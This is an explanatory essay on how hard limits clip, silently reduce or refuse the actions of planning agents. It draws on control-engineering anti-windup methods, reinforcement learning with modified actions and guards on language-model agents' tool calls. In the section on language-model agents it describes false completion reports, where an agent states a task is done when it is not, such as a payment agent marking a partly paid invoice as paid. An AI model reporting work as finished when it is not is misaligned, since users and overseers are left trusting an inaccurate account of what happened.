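# How planning agents behave when hard limits cut back their actions, and what feedback to give them

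## Chosen actions, executed actions and hard limits

A planning agent chooses actions to reach a goal, but in practice those actions usually pass through something else, such as a hard limit, before they take effect. For example, a software agent that pays invoices might order a transfer of 500 dollars from a bank that caps single transfers at 200. The bank sends 200 dollars and replies "success", so the agent marks the invoice as paid. Although nobody has broken a rule, the supplier is still owed 300 dollars.

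Control engineers faced this problem long before software agents existed, because motors and valves also have limits. Much of their analysis carries over to robots that learn by trial and error and to language-model agents. The analysis requires a few terms with fixed meanings.

The *chosen action* is the one the agent sent, here the transfer of 500. The *executed action* is the one that took effect after every limit had applied, here the transfer of 200. A *hard limit*, such as the bank's cap, is a bound on actions that is enforced outside the agent, so the agent cannot exceed it whatever it chooses. An instruction not to transfer more than 200 is not a hard limit, and neither is a penalty for large transfers during training, because the agent could still make a larger transfer.

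"Chosen" refers to what the agent sent, which may differ from what its user wanted. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats the command as issued, rather than the user's goal, as the agent's intention, to distinguish a change to the command after it was sent from a mistake by the agent. If the user owed 50 dollars and the agent ordered a payment of 500, a bank that sent all 500 executed the chosen action faithfully.

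*Carried state* is whatever the agent keeps from one step to the next on the assumption that its actions took effect. For the paying agent, it is a ledger. If the account started at 1,000 dollars, the ledger now shows 500 but the bank shows 800.

### Clipping

The cap replaces an amount that is too large with the largest amount it allows. This is *clipping*, which control engineers call saturation. In their field the limit is usually in the actuator, the device that turns a command into a physical effect. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) notes that a motor has limited speed and a valve cannot be more than fully open. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Integrator Anti-windup* give example ranges of 0 to 3 volts for an electric motor's input and −30 to +30 degrees for a car's steering angle.

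Such limits occur "in practically all control systems", writes Johansson, in *Actuator saturation and anti wind-up*, whose lecture also spells out the clipping function. For a command u and a range from u_min to u_max:

```
sat(u) = u_min   if u < u_min
sat(u) = u       if u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max
sat(u) = u_max   if u > u_max
```

If the allowed range is 0 to 200, sat(150) is 150 and sat(500) is 200. The difference sat(u) − u is how much the limit changed the order, which is 0 for the order of 150 and −300 for the order of 500.

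Outside the range, the function is flat. Orders of 300, 500 and 5,000 dollars all move 200, so you cannot tell from the result which of them the agent sent. This is called *action aliasing*. Small corrections to the command also have no effect while it stays beyond the limit. Åström and Murray describe the feedback loop as broken during that time.

When an action consists of several numbers, clipping commonly limits each one separately. Gymnasium is a software library for training agents in simulation, and its documentation page *Action Wrappers* gives the example of a robot that takes three numbers at a time. Clipping changes the action (5, −2, 0) to (1, −1, 0). The first number was two and a half times the size of the second and is now the same size, so the clipped action is smaller and points in a different direction.

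### Effect, notice and advance knowledge

Anyone who puts a limit on an agent has to decide what the limit does to the action, whether the agent is told when this happens, and whether the agent has access to the limit when it plans. These decisions are independent, but discussions of limits tend to conflate them.

Besides clipping an action, a limit can scale it down, replace it with a different action, or lead to a *refusal*, where the system does not execute the action and tells the agent so. The effect can differ even for a single parameter. According to Google's *Pagination*, a page on its Ad Manager API, a program that requests more than 1,000 results at once gets 1,000, but a request for a negative number gets an error. Twilio also has a maximum of 1,000, but returns an error, *20007*, when a request goes over it.

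A *silent limit* changes or drops an action without any sign to the agent. The bank's cap is silent because the agent receives only "success"; if the result were "success, 200 of 500 sent", the cap would be announced. Yang and colleagues check only for an error flag or an error message about the command's syntax, and count a change as silent if the result contains neither. This test suits the accidental changes they study but fits deliberate limits less well, because it would count "success, 200 of 500 sent" as silent even though that result gives the agent everything it needs.

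Who receives the notice also matters. PettingZoo, a library for simulations with several agents, clips actions that fall outside the range and writes a warning to a log. An operator may read the log, but the agent that chose the action gets no warning, as with the bank's limit.

A limit can be documented in advance even if nothing reports it when it takes effect. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Anthropic's models. Most unsupported fields "are silently ignored rather than producing errors", but the page lists them. Developers can therefore plan around the limit, but only if they have read the page, because nothing will look wrong when they make the call. Gymnasium's clipping code gives no notice of the limits, either beforehand or when it clips an action. It declares an infinite range of permitted actions, which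 is "technically correct" because the code accepts any number, but a program that looks there for the limits will find none.

Textbook planning problems usually assume that the planner knows the limits in advance. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) attach to every state x a set U(x) of admissible actions, and the planner searches only within that set. A payment agent that knows its cap while planning could ask a person to approve the full amount, or split the payment into 200, 200 and 100 if the bank's rules allow it. The agent still needs to be told at the time of the call if the cap reduces a payment, because the bank may lower the cap to 100 next week and the agent would then be planning with an old number.

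Everything an agent learns about a limit, before or after it acts, counts as *constraint feedback*.

### Cut actions and cut observations

Software also shortens what an agent reads. Suppose an agent opens a 10,000-line file and the surrounding program passes on only the first 2,000 lines. The agent may draw wrong conclusions from them, but the reading went ahead as chosen and the file is unchanged. If the agent finds out that lines are missing, it can read the rest. The missing 300 dollars are different because the world is now in a state the agent didn't plan for.

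Requests for long lists lie on the border between cut actions and cut observations. Under Google's interface design rules, a service should reduce an oversized request to the permitted maximum and include a token in the reply when more results remain. This formally cuts an action, since the service executes a request for fewer results than the agent asked for, but in effect it shortens an observation, and the agent can use the token to fetch the rest. The control engineers' analysis adds little here because it starts from the difference between the chosen and executed action, which is zero for a plain cut observation.

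### Three kinds of planner

A *feedback controller* is the simplest. It measures the output of a system, subtracts it from the desired value, and computes a correction from the resulting error. Cruise control does this with a car's speed and throttle. The most common design is the PID controller, whose letters stand for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Åström and Murray quote a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used it. Its command is

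u = k_p · e + k_i · ∫e dt + k_d · de/dt

where e is the error and the three k's are weights that the engineer sets. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the sum of past errors, and the third to how fast the error is changing.

The integral term is there because the proportional term alone stops short of the target. In one of Åström and Murray's examples, proportional control with weights of 1, 2 and 5 leaves 50%, 33% and 17% of the requested change undone, and a weight of 8 makes the system unstable. The integral term removes the remaining error because it keeps growing, and raising the command, for as long as any error persists. Its value carries over from one moment to the next, and it relies on a larger command having a larger effect. At a hard limit, a larger command has no further effect but the integral keeps growing, which engineers call windup.

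More elaborate controllers estimate the system's full state with an observer, a running simulation of the system that the controller corrects with measurements. The ledger problem arises here too, in continuous time. Johansson notes that if the observer still receives the command as the controller issued it, the simulation stops matching the real system once the actuator saturates.

*Reinforcement learning* produces a planner by trial and error. A *policy* is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. After each step, the learner receives a *reward*, a number that indicates how well it is doing. The *value* of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there on. A *discount* is a factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

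Gammelli and colleagues describe the usual learning cycle, in which the learner stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and uses these records to improve the policy. If a limit reduces an action without telling the learner, the record can be wrong. For example, if the learner stores an action of 5 but the simulator executed 1, the recorded reward is for an action the learner did not choose. Value estimates computed from these records can also persist after the episode in which the limit was active.

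Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model the difference between chosen and executed actions. The standard model assumes that actions follow the policy π exactly. Langlois and Everitt add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a occurs in state s when the policy is π. They call the learner's policy the *virtual policy* and the resulting behaviour the *empirical policy*. One simple limit forbids certain actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a policy would turn left with probability 0.5, go straight with 0.3 and turn right with 0.2. If left turns are forbidden, the empirical policy goes straight with probability 0.6 and turns right with 0.4. P_A can also describe the effect of a human interrupting the agent, or of a worn motor.

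A *language-model agent* plans in text. To act, the model writes a *tool call*, a short structured text that names a program and gives its inputs, such as the recipient and amount of a transfer. The *harness*, roughly as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it, is the program around the model that carries out the calls and returns the results. The results go into the *context*, the text that the model reads before it writes its next step. The context also includes instructions, plans and earlier calls, so it holds most of what the agent carries from one step to the next. Hard limits may be in the service that the agent calls, like the bank's cap, or in a *guard*, which inspects each proposed action and allows, changes or refuses it.

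Some changes to tool calls are accidental. Yang and colleagues describe how a command passes through several programs before it reaches its target, any of which may alter it. In one of their examples, a command to print the word "test" loses its quotation marks, so the receiving program interprets the word differently. This is a fault rather than a limit, but as with a silent limit, the agent's account of what it has done starts to differ from what actually happened.

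Such changes are hard to find in the record of a run. As Yang and colleagues observe, it contains the call and the result but not what the receiving program got. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for a related reason. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A *false completion report* is a statement that a task is done when it is not. An agent can make one without being careless. The paying agent had no better answer to give because its only evidence was "success".

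### Accumulated error, repeated attempts and compliant failure

*Accumulated error* is the mismatch that builds up between an agent's carried state and the facts while a limit stays active. After five invoices of 500 dollars under the silent cap, the paying agent's ledger is off by 1,500 dollars. Each entry looks right by itself, and the agent may base later decisions on the total.

*Repeated attempts* begin when the agent can see that it has not reached its goal but not why. It sends the same action again, or a slight variation. This is sensible after a dropped connection, but under a fixed cap it may only waste steps, and sometimes it overshoots the goal. If transfers are capped at 200 dollars, an agent that sees the invoice still open and orders 500 dollars three times will have moved 600, overpaying by 100.

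That overpayment is also a *compliant failure*, a run in which every executed action obeys the rules but the task still ends badly or unfinished. Each of the three transfers was for 200 dollars, the most the cap allows. A check that counts only transfers above the cap would find none in this run or in the one where the supplier got 200 dollars and the agent moved on.

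## Integrator windup and the anti-windup methods that correct it

The integral in a PID controller is about the simplest state carried from one step to the next that a hard limit can corrupt. *Integrator windup and PID controller design* (Baetica, 2015) gives the usual example of a car under cruise control on a steep hill. The throttle is fully open but the car is still too slow, so the integral keeps growing (winds up). When the road levels out, the throttle stays open until the integral comes back down, and by then the car is going too fast.

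### A worked example

Consider a small heated chamber. Its temperature above the surroundings is y, the heating power is u, and

y' = −y + u

where y' is the rate of change of y per second. At constant power, the temperature settles at y = u. The heater delivers at most 1, so the chamber can never get warmer than 1. The controller uses a proportional and an integral term, both with a weight of 1:

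```
e     = target − y
dI/dt = e
v     = e + I          (chosen action)
u     = sat(v)         (executed action, at most 1)
```

Everything starts at zero. The target is 2 for the first 20 seconds, which the heater cannot reach, and then 0.5.

The command v starts at 2, so the heater runs at full power from the beginning and the temperature follows y = 1 − exp(−t). The error never drops below 1, so the integral, I = t + 1 − exp(−t), grows by at least 1 every second. After 20 seconds the integral is 21 and the command is 22.

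Now the target drops to 0.5. The temperature is 1, so the error is −0.5 and the command falls to 20.5. The command keeps falling by 0.5 per second, but it has to reach 1 before the heater's power changes. This takes 39 seconds, and the chamber stays at twice the new target the whole time. Once the command is back within range, the controller works as designed and brings the temperature within 0.01 of the target in about 6 more seconds.

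During the first 20 seconds, the temperature is exactly what an ideal controller would have produced, because full power is the best response to a target of 2. A test that ended there would reveal no problem. The delay afterwards depends on how long the limit was active and on the size of the errors before and after the target changed. If the new target were 0 instead of 0.5, the integral would unwind twice as fast and the delay would be 19 seconds.

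Integrator windup occurs in buildings when a heating controller keeps running while the plant is off at night. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a 2026 review of heating and ventilation control, includes a simulation of an eight-hour shutdown. The accumulated integral held the valve fully open after the restart, and the zone overshot its target by more than 6 °C and did not recover within the simulated period. Switching the controller off along with the plant kept the overshoot below 0.5 °C, as did back-calculation.

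### Back-calculation

Back-calculation adds a term to the integral that is proportional to what the limit cut off:

dI/dt = e + (sat(v) − v) / Tt

Tt is the *tracking time constant*, and a smaller value makes the correction act faster. Below the limit, sat(v) equals v and the extra term is zero, so the controller behaves as it would without that term.

Setting Tt = 1 in the heater example makes the error cancel out, because v = e + I. What remains is

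dI/dt = u − I

so the integral no longer adds up errors but follows the executed action with a lag of about a second. With the heater at full power, the integral settles at 1 and the command stays at 2. When the target drops to 0.5, the command becomes −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 and the controller leaves the limit at once. The temperature is within 0.01 of the target after 4 seconds, compared with 45 without the correction.

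While the target is out of reach, the integral in this example settles at a value equal to Tt. With Tt = 5, it is therefore close to 5 when the target changes, and the heater stays at full power for another 4.3 seconds. If Tt is very small, the integral is close to 0. The controller then leaves the limit immediately but overcorrects, because it needs an integral of 0.5 to hold the new target.

The following table compares several settings. The last row uses *conditional integration*, which is explained next. The accumulated error is the absolute error summed over time after the target changes. The figures are for a device that can cool as well as heat, so u has no lower limit.

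| Correction | Integral when the target changes | Further time at the limit | Lowest temperature | Accumulated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 39 s | 0.50 | 20.5 |
| Back-calculation, Tt = 5 | 4.9 | 4.3 s | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| Back-calculation, Tt = 1 | 1 | 0 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Back-calculation, Tt = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 s | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Conditional integration | 0 | 0 s | 0.28 | 0.71 |

Any of these corrections removes most of the damage. The differences among the last three rows are small compared with the 20.5 in the first row.

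### Conditional integration

Conditional integration holds the integral constant while the limit is active. In the example, the command is over the limit from the start, so the integral stays at 0 for the full 20 seconds. The command then drops to −0.5 when the target changes, and the temperature dips to 0.28 before it recovers.

The method has no constant to tune, but the plain version can get stuck. Suppose the integral is already 2 when the command crosses the limit, perhaps because an operator switched the controller on with an old value in memory. With a target of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the command is 1.5, which is still over the limit, so the integral stays frozen and the heater stays at full power indefinitely. A common remedy is to stop the integral only when the error would push the command further past the limit. Here the error is negative, so the integral could fall.

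Neither back-calculation nor conditional integration guarantees stability in general. Both leave the controller unchanged while its output stays within the limit, and an engineer has to use analysis or simulation to check what happens beyond it.

### The 2026 comparison and its rules for Tt

Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, compared these methods in simulation. Their controllers had a proportional and an integral term, and their processes responded with a lag, like the heated chamber, but also with a delay. They varied four things:

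- the delay, which was a sixth, a half or all of the process's time constant T (1 second for the chamber)
- x, the time constant that the designer wants with the controller running, divided by T, so that a small x means an aggressive controller
- the saturation ratio R, the share of the required action that the limit withholds (holding the chamber at 2 takes a power of 2 and the heater delivers 1, so R is 0.5)
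- the task, which was to reach a new target, to cope with an unreachable one, or to recover from a temporary disturbance.

They scored each method by its accumulated absolute error, relative to back-calculation with the customary setting Tt = Ti. Ti is the *integral time*, the proportional weight divided by the integral weight. Ti is 1 in the heater example, so the customary setting there was Tt = 1.

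No method was best in every case. When the command hit the limit on the way to a reachable target, the customary setting was best for aggressive controllers on processes with a short delay. *Instantaneous back-calculation*, which removes all the excess from the integral in one step, accumulated up to 65% more error in those cases. When the delay was as long as the time constant, the customary setting was the worst, but only by about 7%.

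For unreachable targets, the customary setting was usually best, and at high saturation ratios a wrong choice could be 15 times worse than the best one. The main exception was processes with a short delay and a moderate or cautious controller, where conditional integration did up to 25% better.

The results reversed under disturbances. For processes with a short delay, the customary setting performed worst of all the methods at low to moderate saturation ratios, and for processes with a medium delay it was never the best.

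Caparroz and colleagues then searched for the best Tt for disturbances. It was always shorter than Ti, and when the limit withheld only a little of the required action, instantaneous back-calculation was best. Their simpler rule is

Tt / Ti = −0.3 − 0.63x + 1.5R

with the sampling interval as the smallest permitted Tt. For an aggressive controller (x = 0.2) and a limit that withholds 55% of the required action, it gives Tt = 0.4 Ti. A longer rule also takes into account how long the disturbance lasts. For the same controller and limit, it gives about 0.06 Ti for a disturbance lasting a third of the process's time constant and 0.46 Ti for a very long one. In a simulation of the short disturbance, the longer rule reduced the accumulated error by 38% compared with the customary setting.

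These rules come from simulations, and Caparroz and colleagues tested them on the same family of processes, so they are a starting point for real equipment. Mishra, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation*, found the same trade-off in a simulated robot joint. A tracking constant that is too small can make the joint behave aggressively near the limit, and one that is too large makes it slow to recover.

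### The observer form

Many controllers have internal state other than an integral. An observer's simulation goes wrong if it receives the chosen action while a limit is active, so the fix is to feed it the executed action instead.

An observer for the heated chamber could be

ŷ' = −ŷ + (input) + (y − ŷ)

where ŷ is the estimated temperature. Suppose the command stays at 2 while the heater delivers 1 and the true temperature is 1. If the input is the command, the estimate settles at 1.5. If the input is the executed action, it settles at 1, which is correct.

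With the executed action as input, this form guarantees that the estimation error ŷ − y shrinks at the same rate whether or not the limit is active, because the action cancels when you subtract one equation from the other. The guarantee assumes an accurate model and covers only the estimate, so the controller that uses the estimate may still behave badly at the limit.

The same idea works for a controller without an observer. Caparroz and colleagues describe a general scheme that splits the controller into a part that responds immediately and a part with memory, and uses the executed action to update the part with memory. For the heater's controller, this again gives dI/dt = u − I, which is back-calculation with Tt = 1. The scheme covers everything the controller stores, such as the state of a filter. It has no constant to tune, but this also means the engineer can't adjust how fast the controller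 recovers. The engineer also has to compute the controller's inverse, which can be difficult for complicated controllers.

### Direct linear and model-recovery anti-windup

Later methods use a model of the process to design the correction. *A tutorial on modern anti-windup design* (Galeani, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2009) describes two main approaches.

*Direct linear anti-windup* extends back-calculation. It multiplies the amount that the limit cut off by a set of gains and adds the results to all of the controller's states and outputs, where back-calculation corrects only the integral. A computer chooses the gains to make the number γ as small as possible in

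size of the output error ≤ γ · size of the disturbance

This inequality is the guarantee, and it may hold for every disturbance or only for those up to a certain energy, depending on the process and the design.

*Model-recovery anti-windup* runs a model of the process whose input is the part of the action that the limit removed. For the heater, the model is

m' = −m + (v − u)

so m is the warmth that the chamber is missing because of the limit. The controller receives y + m in place of y, which is the temperature the chamber would have had with an unlimited heater. With a target of 2, it therefore sees an error of 0, and its integral settles at 2. When the target drops to 0.5, the command becomes 0.5 at once and the chamber cools just as it did under back-calculation with Tt = 1. A full design can also add a correction to the command so that m shrinks faster.

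The aim is to return the real output to what it would have been without the limit, whenever possible. For the heater, this follows from the equation because m decays to 0 once v and u are equal again. In general, it depends on the process and how the engineer designs the correction.

In *Anti-Windup Flight Control Design for Agile Aerospace Vehicles*, Pszczolkowski, Wallner and colleagues (2026) compared the direct linear and model-recovery approaches with a classical correction of the integral alone. They simulated a large disturbance to a vehicle whose fins could turn only at a limited speed. The classical version had one gain, the direct linear version had three, and the model-recovery version had six.

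At the disturbance level used for the design, the classical and direct linear versions had the same bound, γ = 0.039. For stronger disturbances, the direct linear bound stayed nearly flat, while the classical one rose more. Pszczolkowski and colleagues tuned the model-recovery version with a procedure that did not itself guarantee stability, but their later analysis gave it a bound close to the direct linear one. In the simulated flight, all three versions handled a disturbance that severely degraded the uncorrected controller, and the classical version did very well despite having only a single gain. The more elaborate methods mainly offer better guarantees, which matter most when disturbances may be larger than any the engineer has simulated.

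### The signal that every method needs

All of these methods depend on knowing the executed action, or at least that it differs from the chosen one. The controller can get the executed action from a sensor on the actuator or compute it from the chosen action and a known limit. Caparroz and colleagues compute it, as do Pszczolkowski and colleagues, who warn that the real limit may differ from the assumed one.

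In the heater example, assuming the wrong limit delays recovery from windup. Suppose the controller uses back-calculation with Tt = 1 but assumes a limit of 10 when the real limit is 1. The correction starts only when the command passes 10, and the integral settles at 10. After the target changes, the heater stays at full power for 17 seconds.

If the limit is silent and the controller assumes that its commands take effect in full, it uses v in place of sat(v). The correction is then (v − v)/Tt, which is always zero, so the delay is 39 seconds again even though the anti-windup code is still running. The paying agent has the same problem under the bank's silent cap. It can't correct its ledger by the unsent amount if it can't find out how much the bank sent.

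Sometimes the controller can infer the executed action from its effects. For the heater, u = y' + y, so the controller can calculate the power from the temperature and its rate of change. But this requires a good model and a process without disturbances. If someone opened the chamber door, the calculation would underestimate the heater's power.

### Limits on speed

Actuators are limited in how fast they can move as well as how far. Under a *rate limit*, the executed action can reach the commanded value, but only after a delay.

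The delay is worst when the command swings back and forth. Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, show that a strongly rate-limited actuator turns a smooth wave into a smaller triangular one that lags behind it. If the command swings by A in each direction at frequency ω, its highest speed is Aω. For an actuator with a maximum speed of V, the lag is

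arccos( (π/2) · V / (Aω) )

once the limit is active throughout the swing. A command that requires twice the maximum speed lags by about 38 degrees, where a full cycle is 360, and one that requires three times the maximum lags by about 58.

A feedback loop's *phase margin* is the additional lag at which it begins to oscillate without settling. If the margin is 45 degrees, then by the formula this happens when the command is about 2.2 times as fast as the actuator, ignoring that the limit also makes the swings smaller. Larger swings increase the lag, so an oscillation can reinforce itself. In a *pilot-induced oscillation*, the pilot is part of the loop. The aircraft responds late, the pilot corrects harder, and the control surfaces fall further behind.

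During the landing on its first flight, in June 1959, the X-15 research aircraft began to pitch up and down about once every two seconds while its horizontal stabilizer moved at its maximum rate of 15 degrees per second. Klyde and Mitchell applied several standard criteria that ignore this rate limit, and all indicated that the aircraft was not prone to such oscillations.

Rate limits can sometimes improve an aircraft's handling. In 1997, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew an aircraft with adjustable handling and tried rate limits from 10 to 157 degrees per second. In one configuration, which handled well without help from the control system, a pilot rated the aircraft 2 with a limit of 20 degrees per second and 4 with no limit, on a scale where 1 is best. The limit had softened an abrupt initial response. Klyde and Mitchell conclude that rate limiting can trigger an oscillation,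 result from one, or occur without one.

Simple anti-windup can also help with rate limits. In *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation*, Sarhadi (2026) simulated steering an underwater vehicle called REMUS through a demanding series of heading changes for 80 seconds. Its rudder could turn 20 degrees to either side, at up to 30 degrees per second. Sarhadi tested two simple controllers, each with one added gain that fed back the difference between the rudder's commanded and actual positions. One controller had no integral term, since windup can occur without one, according to Sarhadi.

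All the controllers became unstable when they did not account for the limits. With the correction, the two simple controllers had a squared heading error about 4% lower than model predictive control, which needs more computation and plans with the limits in advance. Predictive control moved the rudder less, however, and could tolerate an extra delay of 1.45 seconds, compared with 0.12 and 0.37 for the others. The test used one simulated vehicle with one input, and Sarhadi cautions that the result may not carry over to all systems. But the correction needed no model of the vehicle while running, only the actuator's input and output signals.

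### What anti-windup cannot do

The heated chamber cools down by itself once the power drops, so it always recovers, though windup delays it. An *exponentially unstable* process, such as a stick balanced upright on a hand, moves away from its target by itself, and moves faster the further away it is.

The simplest such process is

x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1

where x is the deviation from the target. Suppose x is greater than 1. The strongest possible correction is u = −1, which gives x' = x − 1. This is still positive, so x continues to grow whatever the controller does. From x = 1.1, even with the full correction, x = 1 + 0.1 · exp(t), which passes 2 after 2.3 seconds and 15 after 5. At exactly x = 1, the full correction only holds the process in place. Below 1 it wins, and brings x from 0.9 to 0 in 2.3 seconds. The same holds on the negative side, so the controller can recover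 the process only from states between −1 and 1.

No anti-windup method can enlarge this set, because the method changes only the chosen action, and the executed action must still lie between −1 and 1. Any guarantee of recovery for an exponentially unstable process can therefore cover only a limited set of states.

Anti-windup still matters inside the recoverable set, and it is more urgent than for the heater. Suppose x is 0.5, which is recoverable, but a wound-up integral holds u at +1, which pushes x in the wrong direction. Then x passes 1 after 0.29 seconds, and the process can no longer be recovered.

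A rate limit shrinks the set of deviations from which the controller can recover. If u starts at 0 and can change by at most 1 per second, it takes a second to reach −1, and x grows in the meantime, so the controller can recover only from deviations below 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.63.

In *Respect the Unstable*, the published version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) argues that when control action is limited in size or speed, an unstable system will diverge from some distant starting states whatever the controller does. Stein also simulated a rate-limited controller for the X-29, an unstable research aircraft. The simulated aircraft responded normally to small commands. Larger commands drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and a very small further increase made the aircraft diverge. An operator near this limit may therefore get little warning before the system diverges.

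### The Gripen accidents

The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter built by Saab, is aerodynamically unstable by design, and computers keep it under control. Instability has advantages because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance it, which adds weight and works against the lift of the wings. According to Stein, the Gripen diverged about half as fast as the X-29, which implies that an uncorrected deviation would double in roughly a quarter of a second.

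A prototype crashed while landing on 2 February 1989, on one of its first test flights. The pilot survived with minor injuries. Early reports suggested that the control hardware had worked but the control laws had become unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. Investigators later attributed the accident to unstable oscillations involving actuator saturation. Saab redesigned the control laws, but the aircraft had a second accident from similar causes in August 1993. Saab then redesigned them again, this time successfully.

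Two papers from Saab describe how the company handles the lag that rate limits cause in unstable aircraft. *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, 1996) explains that this lag is serious because the flight control system of such an aircraft typically has a phase margin of 45 degrees. Software limits the speed of the commands sent to the hydraulic actuators so that the actuators don't reach their own limits, but the software limit also adds lag when it is active. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) therefore combines the limit with a correction that reduces the lag. The correction uses feedback, much like anti-windup, which Rundqwist had earlier written about with Åström in *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (1989).

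Moving the limit into software also helps with this kind of correction, because the computer then has the commands from both before and after the limit and doesn't have to estimate what a hydraulic actuator did.

The control surfaces still can't move any faster, though, and the aircraft can't recover from any more states than before. For unstable systems, Stein advises also limiting the operator's commands and verifying that the system can recover from even the worst expected disturbance.

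## Choosing whether a limit should clip, rescale, replace or refuse an action

When an action exceeds a limit, the limit can:

- clip each component of the action separately
- shrink the whole action until it fits
- project the action, which means executing the nearest allowed one
- replace it with a fallback, such as braking
- remove forbidden options before the agent chooses, which is called *masking*
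- refuse the action, perhaps with a chance to revise it.

### Clipping and direction

Suppose a drone receives a command to fly 3 metres per second east and 1 north, but can fly at most 1 along each axis. Clipping changes (3, 1) to (1, 1), which turns the heading from 18 degrees north of east to 45. Rescaling divides both numbers by 3, which gives (1, 0.33) and keeps the heading. After 10 seconds, a drone following the rescaled command has covered a third of the planned distance along its intended line, while one following the clipped command is about 6 metres to the side of that line.

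If only the destination matters, clipping does no harm, because the drone has already flown all 10 metres north and has 20 left to fly east. But if there is a building beside the planned line, the detour could take the drone into it.

Clipping is clearly better than rescaling when the components of an action do separate jobs. If two rooms need heating powers of 3 and 1 and each heater delivers at most 1, clipping gives the second room all the heat it needs. Rescaling would give the second room only a third of that, and the first room would still get 1.

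Clipping is riskier when both inputs affect both outputs, for example

```
y1 =  4·u1 − 5·u2
y2 = −3·u1 + 4·u2
```

Raising both outputs by 0.2 requires the inputs (1.8, 1.4). If neither input can exceed 1, clipping gives (1, 1), which lowers the first output by 1 instead of raising it, and raises the second by 1, five times the intended amount. Scaling both inputs down by the same factor gives (1, 0.78) and raises both outputs by 0.11.

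In *Control of Plants with Input Saturation Nonlinearities*, Doyle, Smith and Enns simulated two processes with this kind of coupling. In the first, the error stayed large under clipping even with conventional anti-windup, which doesn't restore the direction of the executed action. The second was unstable with or without anti-windup. Scaling the whole command by one factor made both behave well, although Doyle and colleagues thought it would be easy to find processes where scaling fails too.

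A more general method picks the allowed action whose effect on the outputs is closest to that of the action the agent chose. In the example above, it picks (1, 0.776), which is almost the same as the result of shrinking. Soroush and Valluri showed in *Optimal directionality compensation in processes with input saturation non-linearities* that the method is identical to clipping when, over a short time, each input drives its own output, as in the two heated rooms.

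Even then, the right choice depends on the task. In *Directional Change and Windup Phenomenon*, Horla simulated two independent outputs that together traced a circle. Clipping traced it poorly, and keeping the command's direction did better because a circle needs the two coordinates to move in proportion. But when a coupled process had to follow sudden jumps in its targets, keeping the direction gave tracking errors 1 to 2% larger than clipping did. A controller that accounted for the limits when computing its command had the smallest error, 9% below the best clipped result, and it changed the command's direction by an average of 65 degrees. Keeping the direction is therefore a reasonable default for coupled inputs, but someone with a model of the process can often do better.

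### Projection, fallbacks and masks

The result of projection depends on the shape of the allowed set. If each component has a separate limit of 1, the allowed action nearest to (3, 1) is (1, 1), the same as clipping gives. If the limit of 1 applies to the drone's overall speed, the nearest allowed action is (0.95, 0.32), the same as shrinking gives. If the two numbers are the loads of two motors that share a power supply and may add up to at most 1, the nearest allowed action is (1, 0), which switches the second motor off.

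Projection also needs a measure of distance between actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that there may be none when the actions are separate options rather than numbers. For instance, it is hard to say whether deleting a file is closer to renaming it or to copying it.

A fallback avoids this problem because it need not resemble the chosen action. It can also be the only option when there isn't time to work out every allowed action. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, and replacement did best on average across five learning algorithms. Both tasks required keeping the system stable, so a safe action probably also helped with the task. In other tasks, a safe action can prevent progress. For example, a delivery vehicle that brakes whenever its plan fails a check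 may never arrive.

Masking leaves no difference between the chosen and executed action, so the limit cannot cause windup. But the system has to work out which options are allowed before the agent chooses. With a language model, it can do this as the model writes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to check and restrict such agents, describes Agent-C, which blocks any continuation leading to a forbidden tool call, so the model writes an allowed call instead. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

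Refusing an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. For example, suppose a controller can recover the unstable process x' = x + u only while x is between −1 and 1. If x is 0.5 and a guard refuses every command, keeping u at 0, x passes 1 after 0.7 seconds. In most software, waiting is safe, and refusing a call may even help the agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which simple checks on tool calls raised task success because the blocked calls would have silently corrupted data the task depended on.

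### Actions that have no smaller version

Clipping and rescaling make sense only where a smaller action is a weaker version of the same action. For example, a robot's joint still turns in the same direction when its torque is halved, and the controller can keep pushing at the next step. But cutting a shell command in half produces a different command, which might delete a whole folder instead of one file in it.

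Whether a partial payment is acceptable depends on the contract. A supplier who accepts instalments will take 200 of the 500 dollars now and the rest tomorrow. A hotel that requires the full 500-dollar deposit may give the room to someone else, and the agent then has to get its 200 dollars back. The two transfers look identical to the bank, so a cap based only on the amount cannot handle both correctly.

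Refusing an action is therefore usually safer than reducing it, unless it is clear that part of the action would achieve part of the goal and that the agent can do the rest later. Refusal leaves the account as it was and lets the agent look for another way to pay. There are exceptions, such as a bill where a part payment would avoid a penalty. The limit can then reduce the payment, as long as it reports the amount sent.

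### Compliant failure

Refusing an action guarantees that it does no harm, but can lead to a compliant failure, where the agent breaks no rule and does not complete the task.

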